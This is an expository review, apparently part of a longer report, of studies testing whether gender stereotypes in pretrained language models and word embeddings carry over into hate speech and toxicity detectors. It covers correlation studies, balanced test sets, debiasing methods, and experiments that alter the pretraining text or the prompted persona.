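Neither finding settles whether the models are poor detectors of hate speech. Most of the tests concern jobs, names and personality rather than threats and slurs, and a model could associate women with beauty and neatness and still catch nearly every misogynistic post. Gnadt and colleagues come closer by asking models whether they agree with sexist statements, and SOS measures associations between groups and offensive words. But a model can reject a sexist statement when asked about it and still fail to flag a similar one in a post. Of the researchers in this section who tested models, only Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who also trained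 hate speech detectors, checked whether a biased model misses more abuse of women.

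## Studies that compare a model's gender bias with its detection errors

According to *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), Steed and colleagues coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" in 2022 for the idea that intrinsic bias carries over into downstream bias. If the hypothesis holds for the detection of hate speech against women, a detector built on a more stereotyped model will treat posts about women worse than one built on a less stereotyped model.

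If a pretrained model's gender bias transfers to the detectors built on it, reducing that bias would improve all of them. Otherwise, a developer could choose the model with the lowest stereotype score and still get a detector that misses abuse of women.

### The usual test

Most studies follow the same steps. Researchers measure the gender bias of several pretrained models, build a detector from each one, and measure how far the detectors' error rates differ between posts about women and posts about men. Then they calculate Pearson's correlation between the two sets of numbers:

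ρ = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² × Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )

Here x_i is the intrinsic bias of model i, y_i is the error gap of the detector built on it, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship.

Suppose four models have bias scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their detectors have false-negative gaps of 2, 5, 4 and 9 percentage points. The correlation between bias score and gap is 2.0 / √(0.2 × 26), or 0.88. It would still be 0.88 if every gap were twice as large, because correlation measures whether the two numbers rise together, not how big the gaps are.

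Four models is also a very small sample for a correlation. Several of the studies below compare only three, and with three models a correlation must exceed about 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Making word embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues dealt with the shortage of models by making hundreds of their own. They used an older kind of word embedding, which represents a word the same way in every sentence. They trained embeddings on English and Spanish tweets with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, then made versions with weaker and stronger gender associations.

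They did this in two ways. First, they deleted sentences from the training text, always less than 5% of it. To weaken a stereotype, they deleted some sentences that fit it, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper. To strengthen it, they deleted sentences that contradict it. Second, they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel to adjust embeddings after training. It can push "she" and "housekeeper" apart and pull "she" and "analyst" together, or do the reverse.

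For each version, the team calculated the WEAT score and trained a detector, a small neural network that could not change the embeddings. They trained the English detectors on a collection of abusive tweets. To compare errors, the team labelled 10,000 test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither. The Spanish data came from a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech against women and migrants.

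The team made 12 comparisons in English, using three versions of WEAT, two algorithms and two error measures (precision and recall), and none showed an overall relationship. This is partly because the correlation between WEAT and the recall gap was moderate and positive when the team had adjusted finished embeddings, but moderate and negative when they had changed the training text, so the two cancelled out. Precision showed no correlation with either method. Two embeddings with the same WEAT score could therefore lead to different recall gaps depending on how the team had produced them, which suggests that WEAT did not measure whatever affected the errors.

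The results for detectors built on unaltered embeddings are just as hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, so a larger share of the flagged tweets about women were false alarms. With word2vec, precision was 4 points lower for hate speech against men. Both detectors were tested on the same posts, so the reversal must come from the embedding algorithm or from chance variation in training. A researcher who had used only one algorithm could have reported a clear gender bias, and its direction would have depended on which one they used. With both algorithms, recall was 6 points lower for hate speech against men, so the detectors missed a larger share of it than of hate speech against women.

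In Spanish, gender bias had no positive correlations with the error gaps, and with fastText the correlation for precision was moderately negative. The detectors were better at finding hate speech against women (F1 in the high 80s) than against migrants (F1 in the low 60s). Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that the posts about women contained clearer markers, such as slurs used only for women. F1 also depends on the proportion of posts about each group that are hateful, which could explain part of the difference.

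The Spanish result is weaker evidence than the English one. It has fewer data points, and the tool that supplied extra words for the adjustments mostly suggested formal vocabulary from news and scientific articles, which is rare in tweets. The adjustments also changed how close male and female words were to pleasant and unpleasant words, but the Spanish WEAT measured how close they were to science and art words, so its score may not reflect everything the team changed.

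For comparison, the team tested English pronoun resolution, in which a system decides whom "he" or "she" refers to. This task produced the clearest positive correlation, but it was moderate and appeared only with word2vec. WEAT and the pronoun test both concern jobs, so an embedding that places "she" closer to "farmer" directly helps a system link "she" to a farmer. It helps much less in deciding whether a tweet is abusive.

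Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute fastText's erratic results to the way it builds words from fragments. Its embedding for "childish" depends on "child", "ish" and many shorter strings, so changing one word's associations also changes those of unrelated words. Modern language models also use fragments. The team expected the relationship between bias and detection errors to be even less clear in these models, but did not test this.

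### Fine-tuned language models

Steed and colleagues tested language models fine-tuned for two English tasks, classifying people's occupations and detecting toxic comments. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023) write that Steed and colleagues found a positive correlation between intrinsic and downstream bias but attributed it to cultural patterns in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. Sivakumar and colleagues, however, list Steed and colleagues' paper among those suggesting that bias does not transfer.

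A pretrained model and the detector built from it can share a bias even if the detector learned it entirely from the labelled posts. If "feminist" often appears near insults both in web text and in those posts, for example, both models will be biased against the word.

Cao and colleagues, also in 2022, compared a wider set of models, including generative ones, again after fine-tuning. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, Cao's team found little transfer and blamed mismatched measures and noisy datasets. In one of the team's comparisons, the intrinsic score came from the probabilities a model gave to pairs of stereotyped sentences, while the downstream score came from a separate classifier that judged text the model had written. A low correlation between such different measures could mean that bias doesn't transfer, or that the measures don't capture the same bias.

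Elsafoury and Katsigiannis criticise both studies for using different intrinsic measures for different tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. They also object that neither paper explains how the error gap between groups in toxicity detection was calculated. The calculation matters because this gap, the quantity of most interest here, could be between women and men or between posts that mention gender and posts that don't.

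Other work supports the hypothesis. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, Jin and colleagues found in 2021 that a pretrained model's intrinsic biases do carry over to the fine-tuned system, and that reducing them before fine-tuning can make that system fairer.

### What happens when the test set is balanced

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis suspected that earlier studies had missed a correlation because their test sets contained different kinds of comments about different groups. They fine-tuned three English encoder models, ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, on about 160,000 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, which people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Because the labels cover toxicity in general, the fine-tuned models do not detect misogyny specifically.

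The original test set had 6,046 comments about women, 10% of them toxic, and 3,716 about men, 12% of them toxic. To balance it, the researchers used software to copy each comment with the gender changed, and kept the original label. Each comment then had a version about women and a version about men, so the share labelled toxic was the same for both.

The gender gaps changed as follows, in percentage points. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, and guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

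| Model | False-negative gap, original | Balanced | False-positive gap, original | Balanced | AUC gap, original | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 8.1 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| BERT | 11.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 8.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The balanced test isolates the effect of the gendered words. More than half of each false-negative gap disappeared in this test, so most of the original gap probably came from other differences between the comments. Toxic comments about one gender may have been harder to recognise. The larger gap is still relevant to people on a real platform, because they face the original comments.

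The published gaps are absolute values, so they don't show whether the detectors make more errors on comments about women or on comments about men. For example, BERT's false-negative gap of 11.1 points could mean that it missed more toxic comments about women or that it missed more about men.

Swapping the gender also assumes that the correct label stays the same. One comment claims that men lie to the police in domestic violence cases, and the swapped copy makes the same claim about women. Both are labelled harmless, though some readers might judge them differently. Earlier researchers had swapped identities only in harmless comments, because an attack that relies on a stereotype about one group may be less toxic when aimed at another. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis also swapped toxic comments, after finding that the most common nouns and adjectives were similar in toxic and harmless comments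 about each group. Common words are only a rough guide to whether a comment relies on a stereotype, since stereotypes such as "women belong in the kitchen" can be expressed in ordinary words.

A model's CrowS-Pairs score correlated positively with all three error gaps on the balanced test set, but not consistently on the original set. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis conclude that intrinsic bias affects a detector's fairness and that unbalanced tests had concealed this. Their two other intrinsic measures support that conclusion less well. In *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, Elsafoury (2023) reports that StereoSet, which also uses stereotyped sentences, gave inconsistent results and that SEAT, a version of WEAT for sentences, correlated negatively with all the gaps.

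The correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and the false-negative gap is about 0.78, but it comes from only nine pairs of scores, for three models each measured for gender, race and religion. Religion accounts for much of the correlation, because every model has both its highest CrowS-Pairs score and its largest false-negative gap there. Without religion, the correlation falls to about 0.41.

For gender alone, the correlation is negative, at about −0.94 across the three models. RoBERTa has the highest CrowS-Pairs score (0.606) and the smallest false-negative gap, while ALBERT has the lowest score (0.541) and the largest gap. This correlation is no more trustworthy than the positive one, because the three gaps differ by only 0.7 points, which chance could easily produce with about 1,000 toxic comments for each gender. The study therefore provides no real evidence that a model with stronger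 gender stereotypes makes a detector with a larger gender gap.

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis also compared intrinsic bias with two features of the labelled data, the differences between groups in the share of toxic comments and in the number of comments. They calculated 27 correlations within single models, each from three pairs of scores. Both differences were largest for religion, then race, then gender, so their correlations with the error gaps were nearly identical. For ALBERT's false-positive gap, for example, the correlations were 0.984 and 0.988, so they can't be used to tell the two features apart. Only one of the 27 correlations exceeds the 0.997 needed for significance, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

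### Associations between women and profanity

WEAT and CrowS-Pairs mostly measure stereotypes about work and character, so Elsafoury tried measuring a bias closer to hate speech. Systematic offensive stereotyping (SOS) is a consistent association between profanity and marginalised groups.

To measure whether a model associates groups of people with profanity, Elsafoury asked GPT-3 for 21 offensive words and 21 nice words and combined them with 78 neutral words for groups. This produced 1,638 pairs of short sentences, such as "You are a dumb woman" and "You are a friendly woman". Elsafoury scored the pairs in the same way as CrowS-Pairs, so a score above 0.5 means that the model associates the group with profanity.

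The scores for gender were low:

| Model | SOS score for women | SOS score for men |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.448 | 0.435 |
| BERT | 0.476 | 0.510 |
| RoBERTa | 0.517 | 0.421 |

Only RoBERTa associated women with profanity more often than not, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The score for women comes from seven words, including "wife" and "daughter", in very artificial sentences. A model might assign a low probability to "You are a dumb wife" and still associate women with insults in longer, more natural text.

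Elsafoury fine-tuned the same three English models on six datasets of abusive text and compared their SOS scores with their F1 scores. The correlation between F1 and the gender SOS score was −0.195 on a dataset of tweets labelled for sexism and ranged from −0.999 to 0.915 on the other five. The −0.999 came from a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, where the three models' F1 scores were 0.934, 0.937 and 0.939, so a nearly perfect correlation can arise from negligible differences in F1.

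Elsafoury reused the results from the balanced Civil Comments test for the gaps between groups. SOS correlated positively with the false-positive and AUC gaps across gender, race and religion. Elsafoury interprets this as an effect on fairness, but adds that the correlations are not statistically significant, possibly because there are so few data points.

In *Thesis Distillation* (2023), Elsafoury reports SOS scores for 15 sets of older English word embeddings, based on similarity to a list of swear words. The score for women was 0.293 in embeddings trained on news and 0.880 in embeddings trained on 4chan and 8chan, forums known for sexist and racist posts. Yet as a group, embeddings trained on social media and forums produced better hate speech detectors than those trained on news or Wikipedia. Detectors probably benefit from embeddings trained on a lot of abusive language, but their F1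 scores don't show whether this training also makes them flag harmless posts about women.

### Removing bias before and after fine-tuning

Correlation is not the only way to test the hypothesis. If intrinsic bias causes a detector's errors, removing the bias before fine-tuning should make the errors more equal. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis tried this with SentDebias, a method that looks for a direction in the model's internal representations that separates sentences about women from similar sentences about men. It then subtracts that direction from every sentence:

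h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the sentence's representation and v is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction. The product h · v measures how far h extends in that direction, and h′ has no component in it. In practice the method can remove several such directions.

They compared this upstream method with changes to the labelled data. In one version, they added slightly reworded copies of toxic comments until about half of the comments on each group were toxic. In another, they added gender-swapped copies of the training comments. They also tried subtracting the gender direction after fine-tuning. The results on the balanced test set were as follows, with the false-negative gap in percentage points and overall AUC in brackets:

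| Method | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 3.9 (0.847) | 3.6 (0.830) | 3.2 (0.851) |
| SentDebias before fine-tuning | 3.2 (0.840) | 4.9 (0.841) | 2.2 (0.856) |
| Extra toxic comments | 0.3 (0.816) | 0.6 (0.817) | 0.5 (0.842) |
| Gender-swapped comments | 1.0 (0.848) | 0.5 (0.837) | 0.9 (0.873) |
| SentDebias after fine-tuning | 0.8 (0.524) | 0.1 (0.478) | 1.9 (0.520) |

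Removing gender bias before fine-tuning reduced the false-negative gap in two models and increased it in the third. The false-positive results are harder to interpret because the paper gives BERT's gap before debiasing as 0.8 points in one place and 9.0 in another, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. If 0.8 is right, SentDebias increased the gap slightly, to 1.1 points, instead of removing most of it.

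SentDebias may also have failed to remove much bias. A neutral CrowS-Pairs score is 0.5, and SentDebias lowered BERT's score for gender from 0.580 to 0.427. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis count this as an improvement, but BERT went from a moderate preference for stereotypical sentences to an almost equally strong preference for the opposite. The same happened with ALBERT. Only RoBERTa ended up much closer to neutral, at 0.467. If SentDebias mostly reversed the bias, its weak effect on detection is not surprising.

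In the SOS study, Elsafoury used SentDebias to subtract a profanity direction from the same models, and the association between gender words and profanity became stronger. The SOS score for gender rose from 0.44 to 0.64 in ALBERT, from 0.49 to 0.78 in BERT and from 0.47 to 0.73 in RoBERTa. The models' StereoSet scores improved, so a developer who checked only StereoSet would have missed the increase.

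Changing the labelled data had a more consistent effect on the false-negative gap. Adding toxic comments nearly closed the gap but made the detectors flag more harmless comments. Gender-swapped comments reduced it in all three models and slightly improved overall accuracy. When Elsafoury and Katsigiannis made both changes to the data, also applying SentDebias before fine-tuning made little further difference to the gap. They conclude that a detector's fairness depends more on its labelled data than on bias from pretraining, and note that Steed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

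However, the test consists of comments and their gender-swapped copies, which favours the best detectors because they were trained on the same kind of data. Elsafoury acknowledges that this may explain their success. It is still unclear whether training on swapped copies also helps detect unaltered abuse, which often differs by gender.

Subtracting the gender direction after fine-tuning reduced BERT's false-negative gap to 0.1 points, but BERT's AUC was then 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. Most of the detectors treated this way flagged either almost everything or almost nothing. The gaps alone can make the method look successful, because a detector that misses all abuse of both women and men has no false-negative gap.

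### Prompted models

A prompted model keeps its pretrained parameters, so there is more reason to expect its biases to survive. Sivakumar and colleagues tested this in English on Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3 models, using a pronoun-resolution test called WinoBias. Each of its 3,160 sentences contains two occupations and one pronoun, such as "The carpenter thanked the nurse because she had helped." The grammar or meaning settles whom the pronoun refers to in half of the sentences, and in the rest it could refer to either person.

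They measured bias separately for each of 40 occupations:

bias = rate of choosing the occupation with a male pronoun − rate with a female pronoun

If a model chooses "nurse" in 30% of the sentences with "he" and 70% of those with "she", its bias for nurses is −40 points. The researchers first checked which occupation the model gave a higher probability as the continuation of the text. They then prompted it with the same choice as a multiple-choice question, sometimes with a few solved examples.

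The correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in all four models, and at least 0.97 when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Instruction tuning didn't explain the result, because versions of Mistral and Falcon without it gave correlations between 0.96 and 0.98.

These correlations are far higher than any reliable correlation in the hate speech studies, but they measure something narrower. Both measurements used the same sentences, model and bias score, and only the form of the question changed. Each data point was an occupation within one model, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared different versions of their embeddings. A correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that a model which associates nurses with women does so however the question is worded, but not that it would miss more abuse of women than another model would.

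The correlation can also stay high while the bias shrinks. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22.0% before prompting to 9.9% afterwards, although the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same. In another experiment, the researchers gave the smaller Llama model 100 solved examples that contradicted stereotypes, with more examples for the occupations where it was most biased. Its average bias fell from 27.8% with no examples to 15.1%, but the correlation was still 0.91.

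Sivakumar and colleagues then looked for prompts that would reduce the bias. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| General instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Self-debiasing through explanation | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
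| Statement that all workers contradict the stereotype | 18.1% | −0.62 |
| Statement that most workers contradict the stereotype | 9.3% | −0.47 |

General instructions barely helped, and self-debiasing slightly increased the bias. The placeholder method worked best on this model, but the correlation stayed at 0.95 with Mistral and 0.93 with Falcon. Prompts containing statements such as "all flutists are men" reversed the pattern in three of the four models. In Llama 3 70B the correlation reached −0.80, so the model's original bias still largely determined its answers, but in the opposite direction. The "all" version also reduced the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 95% to 88%.

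It is unclear how such a prompt would work in hate speech detection. An operator can contradict a stereotype about flutists in one sentence, but no similar sentence corrects a tendency to overlook condescension towards women. Since none of these prompts worked consistently, operators have reason to test any debiasing prompt on the model and task they intend to use.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

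| Study | Language and models | Task | Result for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | English and Spanish word embeddings | Hate speech detection | No reliable correlation |
| Steed and colleagues | English, fine-tuned | Toxicity detection, occupation classification | Positive overall, attributed to shared cultural patterns |
| Cao and colleagues | English, fine-tuned | Toxicity detection and other tasks | Little correlation overall |
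| Elsafoury and Katsigiannis | English, three fine-tuned encoders | Toxicity detection | Positive with race and religion included, negative for gender alone |
| Elsafoury | English, three fine-tuned encoders | Hate speech and toxicity detection | Inconsistent and not significant |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | English, four prompted generative models | Pronoun resolution | At least 0.94 |

The studies disagree partly because they use different bias measures. Correlations tend to be higher when the intrinsic test resembles the task. Both pronoun studies compared associations between gender and jobs with errors about gender and jobs, and both found a positive relationship, though in the older one it was moderate and limited to word2vec. The detection studies compared job stereotypes, or artificial insults, with errors on real comments, so a model could improve on the bias test without any change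 in its errors on real comments.

A detector's errors depend partly on the posts in the test set. If the abuse of women in a test contains obvious slurs and the abuse of the other group doesn't, the detector will seem better at protecting women, regardless of its stereotypes. This may have happened in the Spanish data. Balancing the test set removes such differences, but also removes forms of abuse that only make sense when aimed at women.

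How a model is adapted could matter just as much. Fine-tuning on many thousands of labelled examples may override the associations from pretraining or add new ones, whereas prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. Bias transfer is therefore more plausible in prompted detectors than in fine-tuned ones, but the pronoun results don't establish that it occurs in hate speech detection.

None of these experiments tested a multilingual language model. The only results outside English come from Spanish word embeddings, which share no parameters with other languages. These results therefore can't show whether a stereotype learned from English text could affect a detector's errors in Spanish or Swahili.

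### Why correlation does not show cause

Intrinsic bias may not cause a detector's errors even if the two are strongly correlated. The labelled posts may contain the same stereotypes as the pretraining text, as Steed and colleagues argued. Models also differ in size, vocabulary and training text, any of which could affect both the bias and the errors. For example, if larger models had both more stereotypes and larger error gaps, the two would correlate even if the stereotypes did not contribute to the errors.

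A correlation near zero doesn't rule out an effect either. The intrinsic measure may be too noisy, or two effects may cancel out, as they did in the English tweets. Sivakumar and colleagues say that their correlations are not evidence of causation. Elsafoury calls for causal methods because most of the correlations in the thesis were not significant.

Changing the model and observing the effect is a better test. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this by altering their embeddings while keeping the detector's design and labelled data the same. They found no consistent effect, which is stronger evidence against a link than a lack of correlation would be, at least for older embeddings and the stereotypes that WEAT measures. In a smaller test, Sivakumar and colleagues adjusted some of a prompted model's attention heads, the components that control which words influence one another. They chose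 the heads whose activity differed most, and the change partly reduced the bias in pronoun resolution.

Both kinds of adjustment may change more than the stereotype or leave part of it in place. Researchers can avoid some of that uncertainty by varying the pretraining text and then fine-tuning every version of the model on the same labelled posts, as Feng and colleagues did in 2023.

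## Experiments that change the pretraining text

To test whether pretraining text causes a detector's errors, researchers can pretrain copies of one model on different text, then fine-tune them all on the same labelled posts with the same settings. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference between the finished detectors must come from the pretraining text.

To see whether the text affects bias, they can compare the detectors' false-negative gaps:

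effect on the gap = false-negative gap with text A − false-negative gap with text B

Suppose the detector trained on text A misses 30% of hateful posts about women and 20% of those about another group, and the one trained on text B misses 25% and 20%. The gap is 10 points with text A and 5 with text B, so the choice of text changes the gap by 5 points. Hateful posts about women may be harder to recognise, but both detectors classify the same posts, so that difficulty largely cancels out.

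An experiment that changes the pretraining text can show that the text mattered without showing which property of it did, because two collections of text always differ in several ways at once, such as topic, vocabulary and tone.

### Left- and right-leaning text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind on the English model RoBERTa. They collected news articles and Reddit posts and sorted both by political leaning, using ratings from the website AllSides for the news and existing lists of left- and right-leaning forums for Reddit. The left-leaning forums supplied about 800,000 posts and the right-leaning ones about 930,000. The team removed any text that a hate speech classifier flagged, both to test whether text that isn't openly hateful can still bias a detector and to avoid creating hateful models.

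The team then trained each copy of RoBERTa to fill in hidden words in one of these collections. To check whether the model had picked up the political slant, they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" for the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score on the social scale from 2.97 to −3.03, a large shift from conservative to liberal. Most of the other shifts were small. One of the statements is that mothers should be homemakers first, but a single item is not enough to measure gender bias.

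Finally, the team fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four altered versions on the same 76,736 labelled posts and tested them on about 64,000 more. The versions performed almost equally well, with balanced accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: hateful posts classified correctly and harmless posts classified correctly. Only the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was significantly worse than the original, by 0.4 percentage points.

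On posts about women, scores ranged from 86.03 for right-leaning Reddit to 87.42 for left-leaning Reddit, a spread of 1.4 points. Which group a post was about mattered more than the choice of pretraining text. All four versions scored 2.0 to 4.7 points lower on posts about women than on posts about each of six minority groups (Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Jewish, Asian and Latinx people).

That doesn't prove that RoBERTa was biased against women from the start. The test posts differ from group to group, and those about women may contain subtler abuse or less consistent labels.

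### Fewer misses but more false alarms

Feng and colleagues don't name the measure behind their group scores, but they also report precision and recall for each group, which makes it possible to work out. If p is the share of posts that are hateful, r is recall and q is precision, then ordinary accuracy is:

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − r) − p·r·(1 − q)/q

The first subtraction is for missed hate and the second is for false alarms. For women, the right-leaning Reddit version has a recall of 0.7991 and a precision of 0.7469, which gives an accuracy of 86.03% if 29.6% of the posts are hateful. The other three versions also give 29.6%, and 30% of the whole dataset is hateful, so the scores are almost certainly ordinary accuracy. The share of harmless posts that each version flagged then follows from the same figures:

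| Text added to RoBERTa | Accuracy, women | Average accuracy, six minority groups | Hateful posts about women missed | Harmless posts flagged in the women's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 86.8% | 90.5% | 25.5% | 8.0% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.4% | 90.2% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.4% | 89.5% | 22.3% | 9.9% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0% | 89.0% | 20.1% | 11.4% |

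The version with the lowest accuracy for women missed the fewest hateful posts about them. Its accuracy is low because it also flagged more harmless posts, which outnumber the hateful ones by more than two to one. The version pretrained on left-leaning news raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most abuse. A platform that cares most about missed abuse of women should prefer the first version, despite its low accuracy in the published comparison.

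Pretraining on right-leaning Reddit posts seems to have made the detector more likely to flag posts in general. That version had the lowest precision for nine of the ten groups in the test, all except white people. This does not fit a simple account of bias transfer, in which right-leaning forums would teach RoBERTa to treat hostility towards women as normal and the detector would miss more of it.

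Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities, while right-leaning models tend to be better for dominant groups such as men and white people. The results for men fit this only partly, since the model trained on right-leaning news had the highest accuracy and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest. For women, which models are better depends on whether one counts all errors or only missed hate.

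The pretraining text did change the gap in missed hate speech. After pretraining on left-leaning news, the detector's false-negative rate was 11 points higher for women than the average for the six minority groups, compared with about 8 points higher for the other three collections. This 3-point difference is the most direct evidence here that pretraining text can affect how a detector treats women, but it has no reported margin of error. The overall scores have margins of 0.2 to 0.7 points across the two versions of the hate speech data, and the margins for a single group are probably wider because it has fewer posts.

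All four detectors missed a smaller share of the hate against women than of the hate against men, by 1 to 8 percentage points. However, every recall figure for men corresponds to a whole number of posts out of 368, so the test probably had only 368 hateful posts about men. With so few posts, a difference of a few points between versions could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also lacks two useful comparisons. It reports no group scores for the original RoBERTa, so it is unclear whether the extra text improved or worsened the detection of hate speech against women. The team collected politically neutral text but built no hate speech detectors from the models trained on it. The classifier that removed hateful text may also have missed subtle sexism, perhaps more in some collections than in others.

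Feng and colleagues suggest combining the partisan models so that they offset one another's errors. This raised balanced accuracy to 90.2%, from 88.8% for the best single model. They don't report how it changed the results for women.

### Removing toxic text

Feng's team added text to a model already trained on a much larger collection. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, instead trained English generative models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. They scored every page of C4 with Perspective API, removed pages above a chosen toxicity score, and trained a new model on what remained. They also tried removing the least toxic pages instead, and tested the word list that C4's makers had originally used.

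They then fine-tuned every model to recognise offensive or hateful text and measured its AUC on four tests from three datasets. Separately, they measured how often each model wrote toxic text itself. The changes below are relative to a model trained on all of the text:

| Pages removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in detection | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
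| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Pages with a word on the C4 list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Filtering made the models less likely to write abuse but worse at recognising it. Each stricter threshold weakened detection further, so the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning on labelled examples didn't make up for what the filter had removed.

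The results behind the average of −5.2% vary widely between tests. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written sentences with subtle hate, the strictest filter lowered the AUC only from 91.1 to 90.2, so a developer who checked only this test would have concluded that the filter was almost harmless. On the last round of DynaHate, whose posts are meant to be difficult for detectors, the AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

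The loss of toxic pages is a more likely cause of the worse detection than the loss of text in general. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the text, which might by itself make a model worse. But when Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 for quality instead, they kept only 46% of the text and detection improved by 1.8%.

Smaller differences deserve more caution, since the team's two published sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one test. The two averages are nearly identical, though, and the strictest filter has about the same effect with either set as the baseline.

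None of the detection results are broken down by target, so we don't know whether filtering makes a detector miss more hate against women in particular. Some of the prompts used to measure toxic output mention gender, but the scores combine them with prompts about race and religion. None of the experiments tested whether Perspective removed open abuse but kept polite sexism. If it did, the effect on women could be especially large, because the pretraining text would still contain many of the stereotypes but few slurs or threats.

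### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers should deliberately keep some toxic text. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small English model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each level to reduce the influence of chance.

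The team prompted each model with four solved examples and asked whether sentences from ToxiGen were toxic. Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose, although the paper shows the scores only in a graph. The team had not fine-tuned these models on labelled posts, so the improvement must come from pretraining.

Li and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads. A probe is a simple classifier whose only input is the model's internal activity. If it can separate toxic from harmless sentences, that head carries information about toxicity. With 25% 4chan posts in the pretraining text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average difference was small, but more heads had especially accurate probes.

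Then they found the direction in each model's activity that best separated toxic from harmless text, and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to it. They counted about 6 toxic items for the model trained only on C4 and about 11 for the model trained with 4chan posts. The toxic items are mostly about race, religion and general insults, and neither list contains an obvious slur for women. However, the lists are too short to conclude that the models had learned nothing about misogyny.

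When 4chan posts made up 10% of the pretraining text, the average toxicity of the model's writing on ToxiGen prompts rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on a scale of 100. But this toxicity was also easier to reduce. When the team weakly adjusted the model's internal activity while it wrote, the score fell to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the model trained on C4 alone and adjusted the same way. They argue that a model with a clearer internal concept of toxicity is easier to steer away from it.

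This experiment has the same complication as the filtering one, because models trained on more toxic text were also trained on more text overall. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so adding toxic text raised the total from 20.1 billion tokens to as many as 25.7 billion. Still, the results of the two experiments agree, even though the filtering experiment removed toxic text and used fine-tuning, while this one added toxic text and used prompting. They also agree with Elsafoury's results for word embeddings trained on social media and forums.

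Li and colleagues don't report how well each model detected hate speech against women or any other specific group, or what share of harmless sentences it flagged. A model pretrained on a lot of 4chan text might detect more misogyny but also flag more harmless sentences that mention women. Pretraining RoBERTa on right-leaning Reddit posts had roughly that effect, with fewer misses and more false alarms.

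### Changing the persona instead of the text

Prompting can give a model a political slant with much less computation than retraining it. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told models which political views to adopt, without changing their parameters. They tested eight generative models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They ran each model without a persona and with each of five personas: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist.

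The hate speech test used English posts from the same dataset as Feng's experiment. The team chose 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts for each of ten target groups, 13,320 in all. They gave the model a post and the name of a group, and asked whether the post was hate speech against that group. They read the probability of each answer from the model instead of having it write a reply. They repeated the test with 300 combinations of wording, context and target group for every model and persona, so that the results wouldn't depend on one prompt.

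The personas strongly affected answers to the political questionnaire. One Gemma model moved from −2.73 on the economic scale to 6.94 with a free-market persona and to −7.42 with a Marxist one. The personas affected hate speech detection much less. The average probability of the answer "hate" varied with the choice of persona and with its wording, in each case with a standard deviation of at most about 0.13.

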